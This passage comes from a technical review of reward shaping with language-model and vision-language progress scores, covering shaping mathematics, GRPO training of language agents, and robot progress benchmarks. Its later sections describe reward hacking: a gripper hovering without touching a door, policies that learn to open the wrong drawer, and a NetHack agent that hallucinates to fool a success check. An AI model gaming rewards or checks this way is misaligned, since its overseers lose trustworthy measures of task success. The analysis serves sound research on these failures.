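On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential helped with both view sizes, although the gain over no shaping was only borderline significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499). Without shaping, the agent mainly struggled to find the gap, and this potential leads straight to it. The straight-line potential made no significant difference on LavaCrossing, and it significantly slowed learning on SimpleCrossing with the small view.

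On SimpleCrossing with the small view, the shortest-path potential was accurate, but three of the ten runs that used it never learned the task. All ten runs without shaping did. The agents in the three failed runs went round in loops until time ran out. The other seven runs with shaping ended with success rates of at least 94%.

One possible cause of the failures was a small reward for waiting. When Φ is negative, an agent that stays put receives γΦ − Φ = (1 − γ)|Φ|, or 0.01 per step at the start. Waiting for a whole episode brings 0.96 after discounting, less than the 1 that shaping contributes to an episode that reaches the goal, so waiting is not the best policy. Without discounting, however, the failed agents' timed-out episodes had a total reward of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for episodes that reached the goal. PPO learns from short stretches of experience, and in this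 set-up from rescaled rewards, so the reward for waiting could plausibly have misled it.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except in terminal states, which turns the reward for waiting into a penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the waiting reward cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that the small view may make future rewards too hard to estimate, or that the rescaling may be the cause, but they tested neither explanation.

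The study found no evidence that shaping helps more when the agent sees less, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule this out. It used one set of PPO settings throughout, so other settings might have avoided some of the failures.

### Why stepping into lava paid more

Agents with the straight-line potential died in lava in 53% of episodes during the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, compared with 23% for agents without shaping. With the smaller view, the figures were 58% and 19%. The shortest-path potential also raised the death rate, to 29% with the larger view and 43% with the smaller one.

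The rule that terminal states have a potential of zero explains at least part of this. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5. Lava is terminal, so stepping into it pays

0.99 × 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5.

The distance at the start is about 8.5 cells, so the best possible step towards the goal raises Φ from −0.5 to −0.382 and pays

0.99 × (−0.382) + 0.5 = +0.12.

Dying in the lava immediately gives the agent a shaping reward of 0.5, four times as much as the best step forward. The shaping rewards add up to 1 over an episode whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, and only the goal brings a base reward. The best policy therefore avoids the lava, but the agent has to learn this from rewards that come later.

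Positive scores reverse the signs. If Φ runs from 0 at the start to 1 near the goal, stepping into lava from halfway brings a penalty of 0.5, and the largest bonus for a forward step is 0.11. As in the row of five cells, the step into the goal also brings a penalty, here 0.88.

A penalty on the final step may have slowed the agents with the shifted potential on SimpleCrossing. The shortest path there is 12 steps, so the last step into the goal has a shaping reward of −(1 − 1/12), about −0.92. Under the base reward formula, an agent that takes more than 30 steps receives less than 0.92 for reaching the goal, so its final step brings a net penalty. Early in training, agents usually take more steps than that. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten runs with the shifted potential had a training success rate below 5%, compared with three of ten for the original potential.

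### Scale and shift

Müller and Kudenko (2025) work out which potentials avoid such problems early in training. Suppose every value estimate in a Q-learning table starts at Q₀. The first update for a step compares the shaped reward plus γQ₀ with Q₀, so the estimate rises only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. Reaching the goal should raise the estimate, and ending the episode anywhere else should lower it. If the goal pays r_g and every other step pays r, this requires

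r − (1 − γ)Q₀ < Φ < r_g − (1 − γ)Q₀.

If the goal reward is 1, all other rewards are 0 and estimates start at 0, Φ has to lie between 0 and 1. A language model's score on a 0-to-1 scale meets this requirement if it stays below 1. The negative distances in the lava experiment are outside this range, which is why the wrong ending gave so much reward. If every step has a reward of −1, including the step into the goal, no potential meets both conditions.

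Steps in the middle of an episode need an adjustment when the initial estimates are not 0 or the base reward is not 0. Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state:

Φ_b = Φ + b/(γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

This adds b to the reward for every step that does not end the episode. In a 25-by-25 grid with a sparse reward, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only with the matching b for each initial estimate tested (−1, 0 and 1).

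The adjustment can worsen the problems caused by episode endings. In the same grid, with a reward of −1 per step and estimates starting at 0, b was 1. With γ = 0.95, this lowers the potentials by 20, so ending an episode in any state adds a reward of about 20. Some runs learned very quickly, but others got stuck moving in and out of a state where time had once run out, because the program treats that state as terminal when the episode stops there. Müller and Kudenko advise caution with the shift when episodes are short or when it matters which terminal state the agent reaches. On Mountain Car, the same b of 1 gave the best policies and did not cause this problem.

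They also address small gains that earn a negative reward, by setting the potential to 32 to the power of the score. The gain needed for a positive reward then doesn't depend on the current score. With γ = 0.95, it is always about 0.015, whereas using the score itself as the potential requires a gain of about 0.026 at a score of 0.5. Dividing the exponential potential by 32 keeps it within the range above without changing this threshold.

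Shifting and scaling cannot correct a score that puts two states in the wrong order. That depends on how well the model judges progress.

### Progress scores for robot videos

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduces Generative Value Learning (GVL), which prompts Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate a completion percentage for each of 30 frames from a robot video. When the model saw the frames in order, its estimates rose steadily whether or not the robot succeeded. GVL therefore shuffles all the frames except the first.

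Quality was measured by the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames, which is 1 if the scores always rise and about 0 if they are unrelated to time. The average was 0.74 on RT-1, a set of recordings of people steering robots, but −0.01 on DROID and −0.85 on RoboNet. The low figures are partly due to the recordings, since DROID often has badly placed cameras and RoboNet contains undirected movement. On 250 difficult two-handed tasks, the median was 0.12, or 0.37 when the prompt included one solved example.

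Most of GVL's ability depended on seeing the whole video. When the model scored RT-1 frames one at a time, the correlation fell from 0.74 to −0.08. A potential has to score a state as the agent reaches it, before the rest of the video exists. If a program scores finished episodes instead, the shaping rewards still telescope, but the first state's score remains in the sum and may depend on what the agent did later. Fixing that score at 0 would remove that dependence.

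Bad scores also hurt training. Using GVL to give more weight to productive moments in human demonstrations when training a robot helped on four of seven tasks and hurt on two. Those two, opening a drawer and removing gears, had the lowest correlations (0.09 and 0.19), and the camera did not show enough detail to judge progress.

Progress-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, is closer to what shaping needs because the model scores progress from a single image. The model also receives a demonstration of the task, either as pictures or as written steps with progress values. The benchmark has 3,325 images from 240 recordings. The table shows results for picture demonstrations filmed from the same camera angle as the image or from a different one.

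| Model | Error, same angle | Error, different angle | Rank correlation, same angle | Rank correlation, different angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 20.5 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.9 | 21.9 | 0.883 | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.8 | 30.9 | 0.839 | 0.507 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 21.4 | 45.7 | 0.729 | 0.294 |
| ProgressLM-3B | 10.3 | 15.2 | 0.935 | 0.888 |

The errors are normalised percentages, and lower is better. ProgressLM-3B is a small model that Zhang and colleagues trained to estimate progress, using other manipulation tasks. Many of the other models gave scores that clustered at 0, 50 or 100%. A potential based on such scores would stay flat for long stretches and then jump. GPT-5's rank correlation fell to 0.558 when the demonstration was given as text, because the model then had to work out what each step had changed.

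A high rank correlation is not enough for shaping, because the progress made in a single step is usually much smaller than the errors in the table. The reward for a step is reliable only if the model makes nearly the same error on neighbouring images. VLM-PBRS has the same problem.

### Tests with failures and setbacks

A model that assumes steady progress does well on recordings of successful attempts. In *ROVER* (2025), GVL's scores correlated with true progress at near or above 0.5 on most groups of near-expert videos but deviated strongly from it on unfinished ones. *HELP* (2026) therefore tests expert recordings separately from those with failed grasps, wrong objects, drops and recoveries. *Robometer* distinguishes three kinds of failure. The score should fall sharply after an accident that cannot be undone, such as a spill, level off or fall when an attempt stalls, and stay low when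 smooth behaviour does the wrong task.

In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out that comparing progress scores with elapsed time penalises a model for correctly lowering its score after a setback. They released 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, 263 of them with labelled mistakes, and compared scores with a progress curve that falls during mistakes. Their network, REMORA, uses earlier frames to predict several possible progress values. It then chooses, from the likely values, the one closest to its last estimate.

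On the bottle task, where 25 of 120 test recordings contained mistakes, REMORA's average error was 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the median prediction instead raised the error to 0.060. SARM, an earlier method trained on the same labels, had an error of 0.035 and ordered the states slightly better (0.978 against 0.959). REMORA's estimates changed much more smoothly, which matters for rewards based on differences between estimates. Both methods are far more accurate than the general models above but need labelled recordings of the specific task.

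The progress curve is itself a simplification because it falls no faster during a mistake than it was rising before. Mistakes on the bottle task last under two seconds on average, so one of average length that undoes ten seconds of work lowers the curve by less than two seconds' worth of progress. Even a network that learned this curve perfectly would understate such setbacks.

Newer general models do better with a different prompt. In the D&A method, the model first describes what the robot did without knowing the instruction, then defines what success would look like and scores the description against it. On three benchmarks, D&A with GPT-6 Astra beat every other method compared, including models trained on robot data. For training on recorded data, Memmel and colleagues treat the scores as a potential and compare moments several steps apart, where real progress is easier to tell from noise.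 Their formula leaves out γ, and they use it to select or label training data, so policy invariance does not apply.

*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) corrects scores that approach the maximum too early, then uses them only to set the agent's initial value estimates. It makes no more queries after that.

More accurate scores seem to produce better agents. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained agents on three simulated tasks using reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and the agents' final performance. Each model gave one score for a whole episode, though, so the result does not show how accurate a potential has to be from one step to the next. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) also warns against inferring that scores are accurate because an agent improved,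 since an agent can improve even when the scores do not measure progress faithfully.

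## Progress scores for training language agents

In the methods so far, a language model guides a separate and usually much smaller agent, but a language model can also be the agent. The agent reads a task such as cleaning a cup, writes a command, reads the environment's reply and writes the next command, often for 30 steps or more. The state is the text of the interaction so far, called the context, so nobody has to translate states into words. The base reward is usually sparse.

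### GRPO

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Unlike PPO, GRPO has no critic. The model instead makes a group of attempts at the same task, often eight, and GRPO compares their rewards. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R + ε),

where R_i is the attempt's reward and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.

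*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu et al., 2026) gives an example in which an agent must move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off two others. Attempt A reads the alarm list and stops, attempt B makes two of the three changes, and attempt C makes all three. With a reward of 1 for success, the advantages are −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15. A and B get the same penalty, and within each attempt, a useful command gets the same credit as a useless one. If the group contained only A and B, both advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

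Groups in which every attempt fails are common when tasks are hard. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TEV* that with eight attempts, this happens in 66% of groups at p = 0.05 and in 92% at p = 0.01.

### Why potential-based shaping has no effect on a whole-episode score

Potential-based shaping has no effect under GRPO. If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, the discounted shaping rewards of every attempt add up to −Φ(start). All attempts in a group start from the same state, so this sum is the same for each, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The optimal policy is preserved because training is exactly what it would have been without shaping. Ma and colleagues note in an appendix that with a terminal potential of zero, groups in which every attempt fails go back to having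 zero advantages.

To get a signal from whole-episode scores, a method has to let the attempts keep different totals. The simplest way is to leave the last potential in place, so that an attempt's score is

S = R + c × (Φ(end) − Φ(start)),

where c sets the weight of progress. Ma and colleagues define Φ as the share of the task's acceptance checks that the current state passes, and use c = 0.5.

| Attempt | Checks passed | Outcome reward | Advantage | Score with progress | Advantage |
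|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.78 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.33 | −0.35 |
| C | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.50 | 1.13 |

A success always scores higher than a failure. Ma and colleagues prove that the optimal policies stay the same if some policy can complete the task every time. But an agent in training may be far from such a policy, and the scores can then favor an agent that never finishes the task. For example, an agent that always stops halfway scores 0.25, while one that succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages only 0.15.

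Hu and colleagues also keep the last potential, with a weight of 0.25, and say that this deliberately changes the objective. Their tasks are long computer jobs, such as rebuilding a corrupted sales database, and a program computes Φ by comparing the agent's files with a hidden answer key. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, training on the outcome alone left the average graded score unchanged at 0.25, while adding progress raised it to 0.29. The share of tasks solved in at least one of five tries rose from 0.06 to 0.11, which would fit the model solving one more task in a set of 18.

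They also tried using Φ itself as the reward on every turn. The graded score was the same, 0.29, but the attempts became longer, and more of them ran out of context before the agent submitted its work.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) measures progress by comparing an attempt with a reference solution, and rewards each segment of the attempt according to the change in that measure. It keeps the terminal potential only for failed attempts, again as partial credit.

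### World Potential Model

Acceptance checks and answer keys exist only where someone has written them. Some systems, including AgentPRM and ProgRM (both 2025), instead learn to score an agent's progress. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ordinary pretrained model can judge progress without being trained to do so.

Their basic question to the model is a pairwise ranking: which of two contexts from the same task has made more progress? They ask about what the agent has already done, not how likely it is to succeed. Since rankings have no zero point or upper limit, Zhao and colleagues add a scale to each task:

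1. A model reads the task description and one successful expert trajectory, and writes 4 to 10 intermediate milestones. Each describes a state, such as holding the cup, rather than a step of the demonstration.
2. The model gives each milestone a number between 0 (not started) and 1 (finished). In the paper's example, finding the cup is worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40.
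3. During training, a frozen model reads the current context and names the milestone that best describes it. The number of that milestone is Φ. The judge does not see the expert trajectory.

The training step uses only the milestone question, so the rankings do not affect the reward. They are evidence that the model can judge progress.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven open models in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). The models ranked 92.5% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose the right milestone 74.7% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for guessing. Qwen3-VL-32B, the judge used for training, chose the right milestone 87% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld.

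The ranking test was probably easier than the comparisons needed in training. In ALFWorld, the correct ranking was based on the length of the remaining expert plan divided by the plan's initial length, and Zhao and colleagues dropped pairs whose values differed by 0.12 or less. In a ten-step plan, one step changes this value by 0.1, so the test left out pairs a single step apart. This matters less with milestones, because Φ changes only when the agent reaches or loses one.

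### The parameter ρ

Zhao and colleagues credit each step with the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. The reward for moving from context x_t to x_{t+1} is the base reward plus γΦ(x_{t+1}) − Φ(x_t). The sum uses the discount factor β = γρ instead of γ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1.

Take a score k steps ahead, Φ(x_{t+k}). It enters the sum twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves:

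- The arrival contributes β^(k−1) × γΦ(x_{t+k}).
- The departure contributes −β^k × Φ(x_{t+k}), which equals −β^(k−1) × γρΦ(x_{t+k}).

Together they leave

γ(1 − ρ)β^(k−1) × Φ(x_{t+k}).

At ρ = 1 this is zero, so every intermediate score cancels. If the episode has H steps left, the potential terms reduce to

−Φ(x_t) + γ^H Φ(x_T),

where x_T is the last context. The first term is already fixed when the agent chooses its action. A policy-gradient method can subtract such a number without changing its average update, although the subtraction can make the updates less noisy. The second term is partial credit for where the attempt ended.

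With ρ below 1, the intermediate scores stay in the sum, so the agent gets more credit for making progress early and keeping it. For example, two failed attempts at the cup task might each last four steps and end at 0.40. The scores after each step are 0.25, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40 in the first attempt, and 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.40 in the second. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 1, the first step of either attempt gets a credit of 0.384. At ρ = 0.95, the value that Zhao and colleagues use, that step gets 0.378 in the first attempt and 0.340 in the second.

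Classical shaping cannot express this preference. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that for ρ between 0 and 1 their method is not the "classical policy-invariant shaping construction". The method also penalises setbacks that the task requires. If the agent has to put the cup down to open a cupboard and the score drops by 0.4 for one step, the credit of the step before last falls by about 0.019. As with the missing γ in Lin and colleagues' method, the mismatch between γ and β slightly rewards pacing back and forth. An agent whose score goes from 0.25 to 0.40 and back gains about 0.003.

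These amounts are small compared with the base reward of 10 for success. Setting ρ to 1 would not restore the guarantee either, because failed attempts keep their last score. Zhao and colleagues did not tune ρ or compare different values, so we cannot tell from their experiments how much of the benefit comes from the intermediate scores.

### What the comparison with GRPO isolates

Zhao and colleagues trained three models, with 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and compared their method with GRPO using only the outcome reward. Each entry is the success rate averaged over three random seeds.

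| Model | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: with scores | ScienceWorld: GRPO | ScienceWorld: with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 60.5% | 51.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 53.6% | 43.0% | 46.1% |

The gains range from 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between seeds. In Ma and colleagues' experiments on another benchmark, the standard deviation of GRPO's success rate across three seeds was between 0.6 and 3.7 points, so the smallest gains could be noise. But results were better with the scores in all six comparisons, which would happen by chance one time in 64 if the comparisons were independent.

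The cause of the gains is less clear, because several things changed together. Besides adding progress scores, the new method credits each step separately, whereas GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit. It also discounts the outcome, which favors finishing quickly. With β = 0.9405, a success worth 10 is worth 5.8 to a step with nine more to go and 1.7 to a step with 29 more to go. Each training task also came with a successful demonstration, which was used to write the milestones, and GRPO's agents had no such help.

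An experiment that removed the scores but kept the credit for each step and the discount would have separated some of these effects. The closest available substitute is a comparison by Ma and colleagues, who trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across several simulated apps, and gave the same progress signal at different levels of detail. In their method, ProCredit, the credit for a turn is the sum of two parts. One compares the whole attempt's score with the scores of the rest of the group, and the other depends on the outcome plus the progress made in that turn and later ones. The table shows success rates on the 168 ordinary test tasks, again with three seeds.

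| Method | 4B model | 9B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| GRPO with final progress in the score | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| ProCredit, no discounting | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.1% |

Adding final progress to the score helped little, although it gave a signal to about half of the failed groups at 4B. The gain appeared when each turn got credit for its own progress. As explained above, subtracting the progress made before a turn leaves the average update unchanged, so the gain more likely came from less noisy credit than from a better objective.

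Discounting reduced performance by 3 to 13 points. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit more than 90% of the time, and the agents learned to take fewer turns. Performance fell most on medium and hard tasks, which need more turns. World Potential Model discounts slightly more steeply and still beat GRPO, so either rushing does less harm on its tasks or its scores help more than the discount hurts.

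Unlike ProCredit's exact checks, a language-model judge makes mistakes, and GRPO can magnify them because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. If eight attempts all fail and the judge wrongly scores one of them 0.05 higher than the rest, that attempt gets the same advantage as a lone success would. World Potential Model standardises over all the steps in a group, so its advantages differ, but small differences in score within a group of failures still produce full-size updates. The judge must also read every step, so one update with 16 tasks, eight attempts each and up to 30 actions per attempt can take 3,840 judgements. VLM-PBRS uses 5,000 comparisons for a whole task.

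### A reward for reasoning that claims invariance

Language models also train on single questions, writing a long chain of reasoning before each answer. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built a scorer for this reasoning. A language model compared pairs of reasoning texts for coherence and waste, and a smaller network learned to score texts from about 103,000 of these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model. All the texts led to correct answers, so the scorer learned to judge the quality of the reasoning separately from the answer.

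The reward for an answer is

r = v × (1 − α + α × s), with α = 0.2,

where v is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and s is the score squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one between 0.8 and 1. Zhang and colleagues state as a theorem that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as correctness alone.

A simple case contradicts this claim. Suppose the model can answer a question correctly in two ways, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Both answers are optimal if the reward depends only on correctness. Under the new reward they earn 0.98 and 0.86, so only the first is optimal.

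The error is in the last term of the telescoping sum. The derivation treats the score as a potential for every partial answer and sets it to 0 for the bare question. The shaping rewards then add up to the discounted score of the finished answer, which becomes the bonus. But a finished answer is a terminal state, and the 1999 theorem requires its potential to be zero, so the bonus would vanish. The potential also depends on whether the answer will be correct, which the partial answer does not determine.

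A weaker claim does hold. If the model can answer every question correctly, any policy that maximises the new reward will answer them all correctly and pick the best-scored reasoning. A model that cannot may give up some accuracy for higher scores. For example, 85% correct answers with scores near 1 earn about 0.85, while perfect accuracy with scores near 0 earns about 0.80. The best policy under the new reward still always has at least 80% of the highest accuracy the model could reach.

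In their second theorem, Zhang and colleagues attribute faster improvement to the score ranking some correct answers above others, which a whole-answer bonus that left them all equally good could not do. Across three models and two groups of benchmarks, training with the scorer raised average accuracy by 2.0 to 3.9 points over training on correctness alone. The scorer ranks only correct answers, so when every answer in a group is wrong, the advantages are still zero.

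## Agents that exploit a language or vision-language scorer

Many systems reward the agent with the score itself at every step instead of the change in score. In the row of five cells, cell 3 has a score of 0.7, and the goal beside it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent that can stand still earns 0.7 per step in cell 3. With γ = 0.9, staying there forever is worth 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7, while moving to the goal is worth 1, so the best policy is to stay in cell 3. If the agent has to keep moving, it can still earn about 4.9 by pacing between cells 2 and 3. This happens even though the score is accurate, since cell 3 is the closest cell to the goal.

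With the difference form, standing in cell 3 gives 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.07 per step, or a discounted total of −0.7, and finishing gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Finishing is better by 1, as in the base task. The same holds for a state that the scorer overrates, because the agent gains the score on arrival and loses it by leaving or staying.

### The gripper that never touched the door

Early vision-language scorers were mostly similarity models like CLIP. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used LIV, a similarity model made for robots, to train agents on ten Meta-World tasks. At every step, it added 0.05 times LIV's similarity score to the sparse reward. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

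| Reward | Open door | Open drawer | Reach a point | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse only | 50 | 20 | 60 | 37 |
| Sparse + similarity | 0 | 0 | 80 | 28 |
| Similarity only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse + similarity, with a second agent | 80 | 40 | 100 | 54 |
| FuRL | 100 | 80 | 100 | 76 |

On the door task, the similarity reward led the agent to move the gripper to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. The gripper stayed there, and the agent never completed the task during training. The sparse reward couldn't correct this because the agent never received it. So the agent may have failed because it didn't explore enough, and hovering may not have been the best policy under the combined reward. The harm also varied with the model. When Fu and colleagues used CLIP instead of LIV, agents averaged 38%, about the same as with the sparse reward alone.

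FuRL adds a second agent, trained only on the sparse reward, that takes turns with the first within an episode and can move the robot out of a trap. It then trains two small networks on top of LIV to score images from successful attempts above images from failed ones, and later images in a successful attempt above earlier ones. Before the first success, the networks learn from how closely images resemble a picture of the goal. The corrected similarity still rewards the agent for being in a state, so policy invariance does not hold. No method in the comparison solved the peg-insertion or pick-and-place task.

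### False positives and false negatives

A scorer can reward behaviour that doesn't fit the instruction (a false positive) or fail to reward behaviour that does (a false negative). Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, argue that false positives do more harm. They tested versions of PixL2R and ELLM that had been fine-tuned on expert play. The test environments were Montezuma's Revenge, Crafter, and a Minigrid task with several instructions in sequence. In all three, agents with either reward did worse than agents with no language reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to fetch a key and leave the room, but it received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

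Part of the cause is that similarity scores change little when order or negation changes. Huang and colleagues reversed recordings, put "do not" in front of instructions, swapped the order of two subtasks and cut recordings short. The recordings and instructions no longer matched, but the models still gave the pairs high scores.

To compare the two kinds of error, they built an artificial scorer that knew the correct subgoals. One version removed x% of the rewarding states. The other kept them all and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. Agents performed worse with the second version, but the comparison is uneven because the same percentage can produce very different numbers of errors. If a map has ten rewarding states and 1,000 locations, 10% means one error in the first version and 100 in the second.

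The result may also not hold for potentials, which act like starting values. Agents tend to revisit states whose starting values are too high and correct those values, but they avoid states whose values are too low.

Their remedy, BiMI, rewards an instruction only once, and only if the similarity exceeds a threshold set from examples of correct behaviour. It also subtracts from the reward the share of recent steps on which the scorer judged that instruction fulfilled. If the scorer did so on 30% of those steps, the reward is 0.7 instead of 1.

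| Reward added to the base reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| PixL2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| PixL2R + BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| PixL2R + BiMI + novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Huang and colleagues report these gains relative to PixL2R without the remedy. By that comparison, the last row is 88% better in Montezuma's Revenge, 364% better in Minigrid and 17% better in Crafter. Compared with the novelty bonus alone, it is 53% better in Montezuma's Revenge, 4% better in Minigrid and 44% worse in Crafter. Only the Montezuma result is good evidence that the repaired language reward added something useful.

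### Robots that open the wrong drawer

By 2026, researchers had trained vision-language models specifically to score robot videos, and scoring errors had become less crude. In examples from Lee and colleagues, Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and 2 out of 5 to one that had successfully opened a drawer. The benchmark in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests whether a model scores the same recording differently when the instruction is paraphrased.

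Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a policy using only a vision-language model's yes-or-no success judgments. On a task that requires fitting a nut onto a peg, the predicted reward rose during training but the robot never completed the task. In their examples, the model classified the attempt as a success while the robot was still picking up the nut.

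Agents do not always exploit such rewards. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), agents trained only on a model's reward also increased the true reward. A steady gap remained between the two rewards, but the true reward did not decline before the training budget ran out. However, a study from October 2026 found that a rising true reward is weaker evidence against exploitation than it seems.

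Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, fine-tuned a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The wrong choice was an upper drawer that was already partly open. They first used Robometer's success probability as the reward for each attempt, then repeated the training with other rewards. Before fine-tuning, the policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 14.1%. The table shows the change after training, in percentage points.

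| Reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's own training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

In the usual test of accuracy, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures were easy to score because little happened in them. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

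Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. Each outcome's new share is proportional to

old share × e^(score/τ),

where a smaller τ lets the policy move further. Suppose right and wrong drawers both score 0.7, other failures score 0.2, and τ is 0.5. These scores are invented, but the starting shares are the measured ones. The right drawer then rises from 17.2% to 30.4% and the wrong one from 14.1% to 24.9%, both at the expense of the other failures. Scoring the right drawer at 0.9 does not prevent this, because the wrong drawer still rises to 21.7%. What matters is whether an error scores above the attempts it can replace.

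This makes the problem predictable before training. In a stacking task with three arrangements of cubes, Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in only one of them. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

The errors also transferred to a real robot arm. Policies trained in simulation on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on true completion and 8.3% before fine-tuning. All success rates were low, at most 20%.

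Robometer's recipe ends an episode when the predicted success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related experiment, 89% of wrong-drawer attempts and 73% of successful ones met this criterion. A scorer that decides when the task is over can therefore stop the robot before it can correct its mistake.

### The hallucinated oracle

An agent can also exploit the base reward with skills it learned from the scorer. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 rank pairs of text messages from NetHack, a game in which the player descends through a dungeon full of monsters. They trained a network on the rankings and used it to reward the agent for the messages that appeared as it played. Agents trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself.

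In the hardest task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. With Motif's reward added to the base reward, agents succeeded about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first level. They survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, killed it and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations. They then avoided fighting and waited until a nearby monster appeared to them as the oracle. The success check was based on what was on the screen, so it counted this as finding the oracle.

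Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". Agents trained on the base reward alone did not find the trick, and neither reward encourages it by itself. The agent learned to survive from the language model's preferences, and surviving let it reach a loophole in the success check. Potential-based shaping would not have closed the loophole, because it preserves the best policies of the base reward, including any that use hallucination.

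With a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. Agents also learned the task with the original prompt and a corrected success check, but succeeded less often.

### Comparing four forms of model reward

The comparison of reward forms that Müller and Kudenko summarise comes from *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* by Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), who trained agents on model-generated rewards alone. They tested four forms of reward: rewards learned from pairwise rankings, direct scores, code and similarity scores. The tests covered web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and Meta-World, with ten runs per setting. Only rewards learned from pairwise rankings worked in all four domains. Direct scores did nearly as well on the web tasks, which have short episodes,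 but much worse on NetHack. Similarity scores did worst overall.

The models were Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images. A stronger model might write better code or give more accurate direct scores, so the order could differ with 2026 models.

Agents trained with rankings succeeded only 15% of the time on the Meta-World task of sweeping an object into a hole. Fine-tuning PaliGemma on about 100 captioned images improved results significantly.

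In NetHack, an agent can exploit a reward learned from rankings by triggering the same message repeatedly. To prevent this, Motif divides each message's reward by the cube of the number of times it has appeared in the episode. The second appearance earns an eighth of the first and the third a 27th, so repeating a message forever adds only about 20% to the first reward. Klissarov and colleagues found that they could replace the count by having the model compare sequences of observations instead of single ones, with a prompt that asked it to avoid repetitive sequences. This worked about as well, but performance collapsed when they collected all the rankings before training, or when the reward depended only on the current observation.

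### Remedies and the errors they leave

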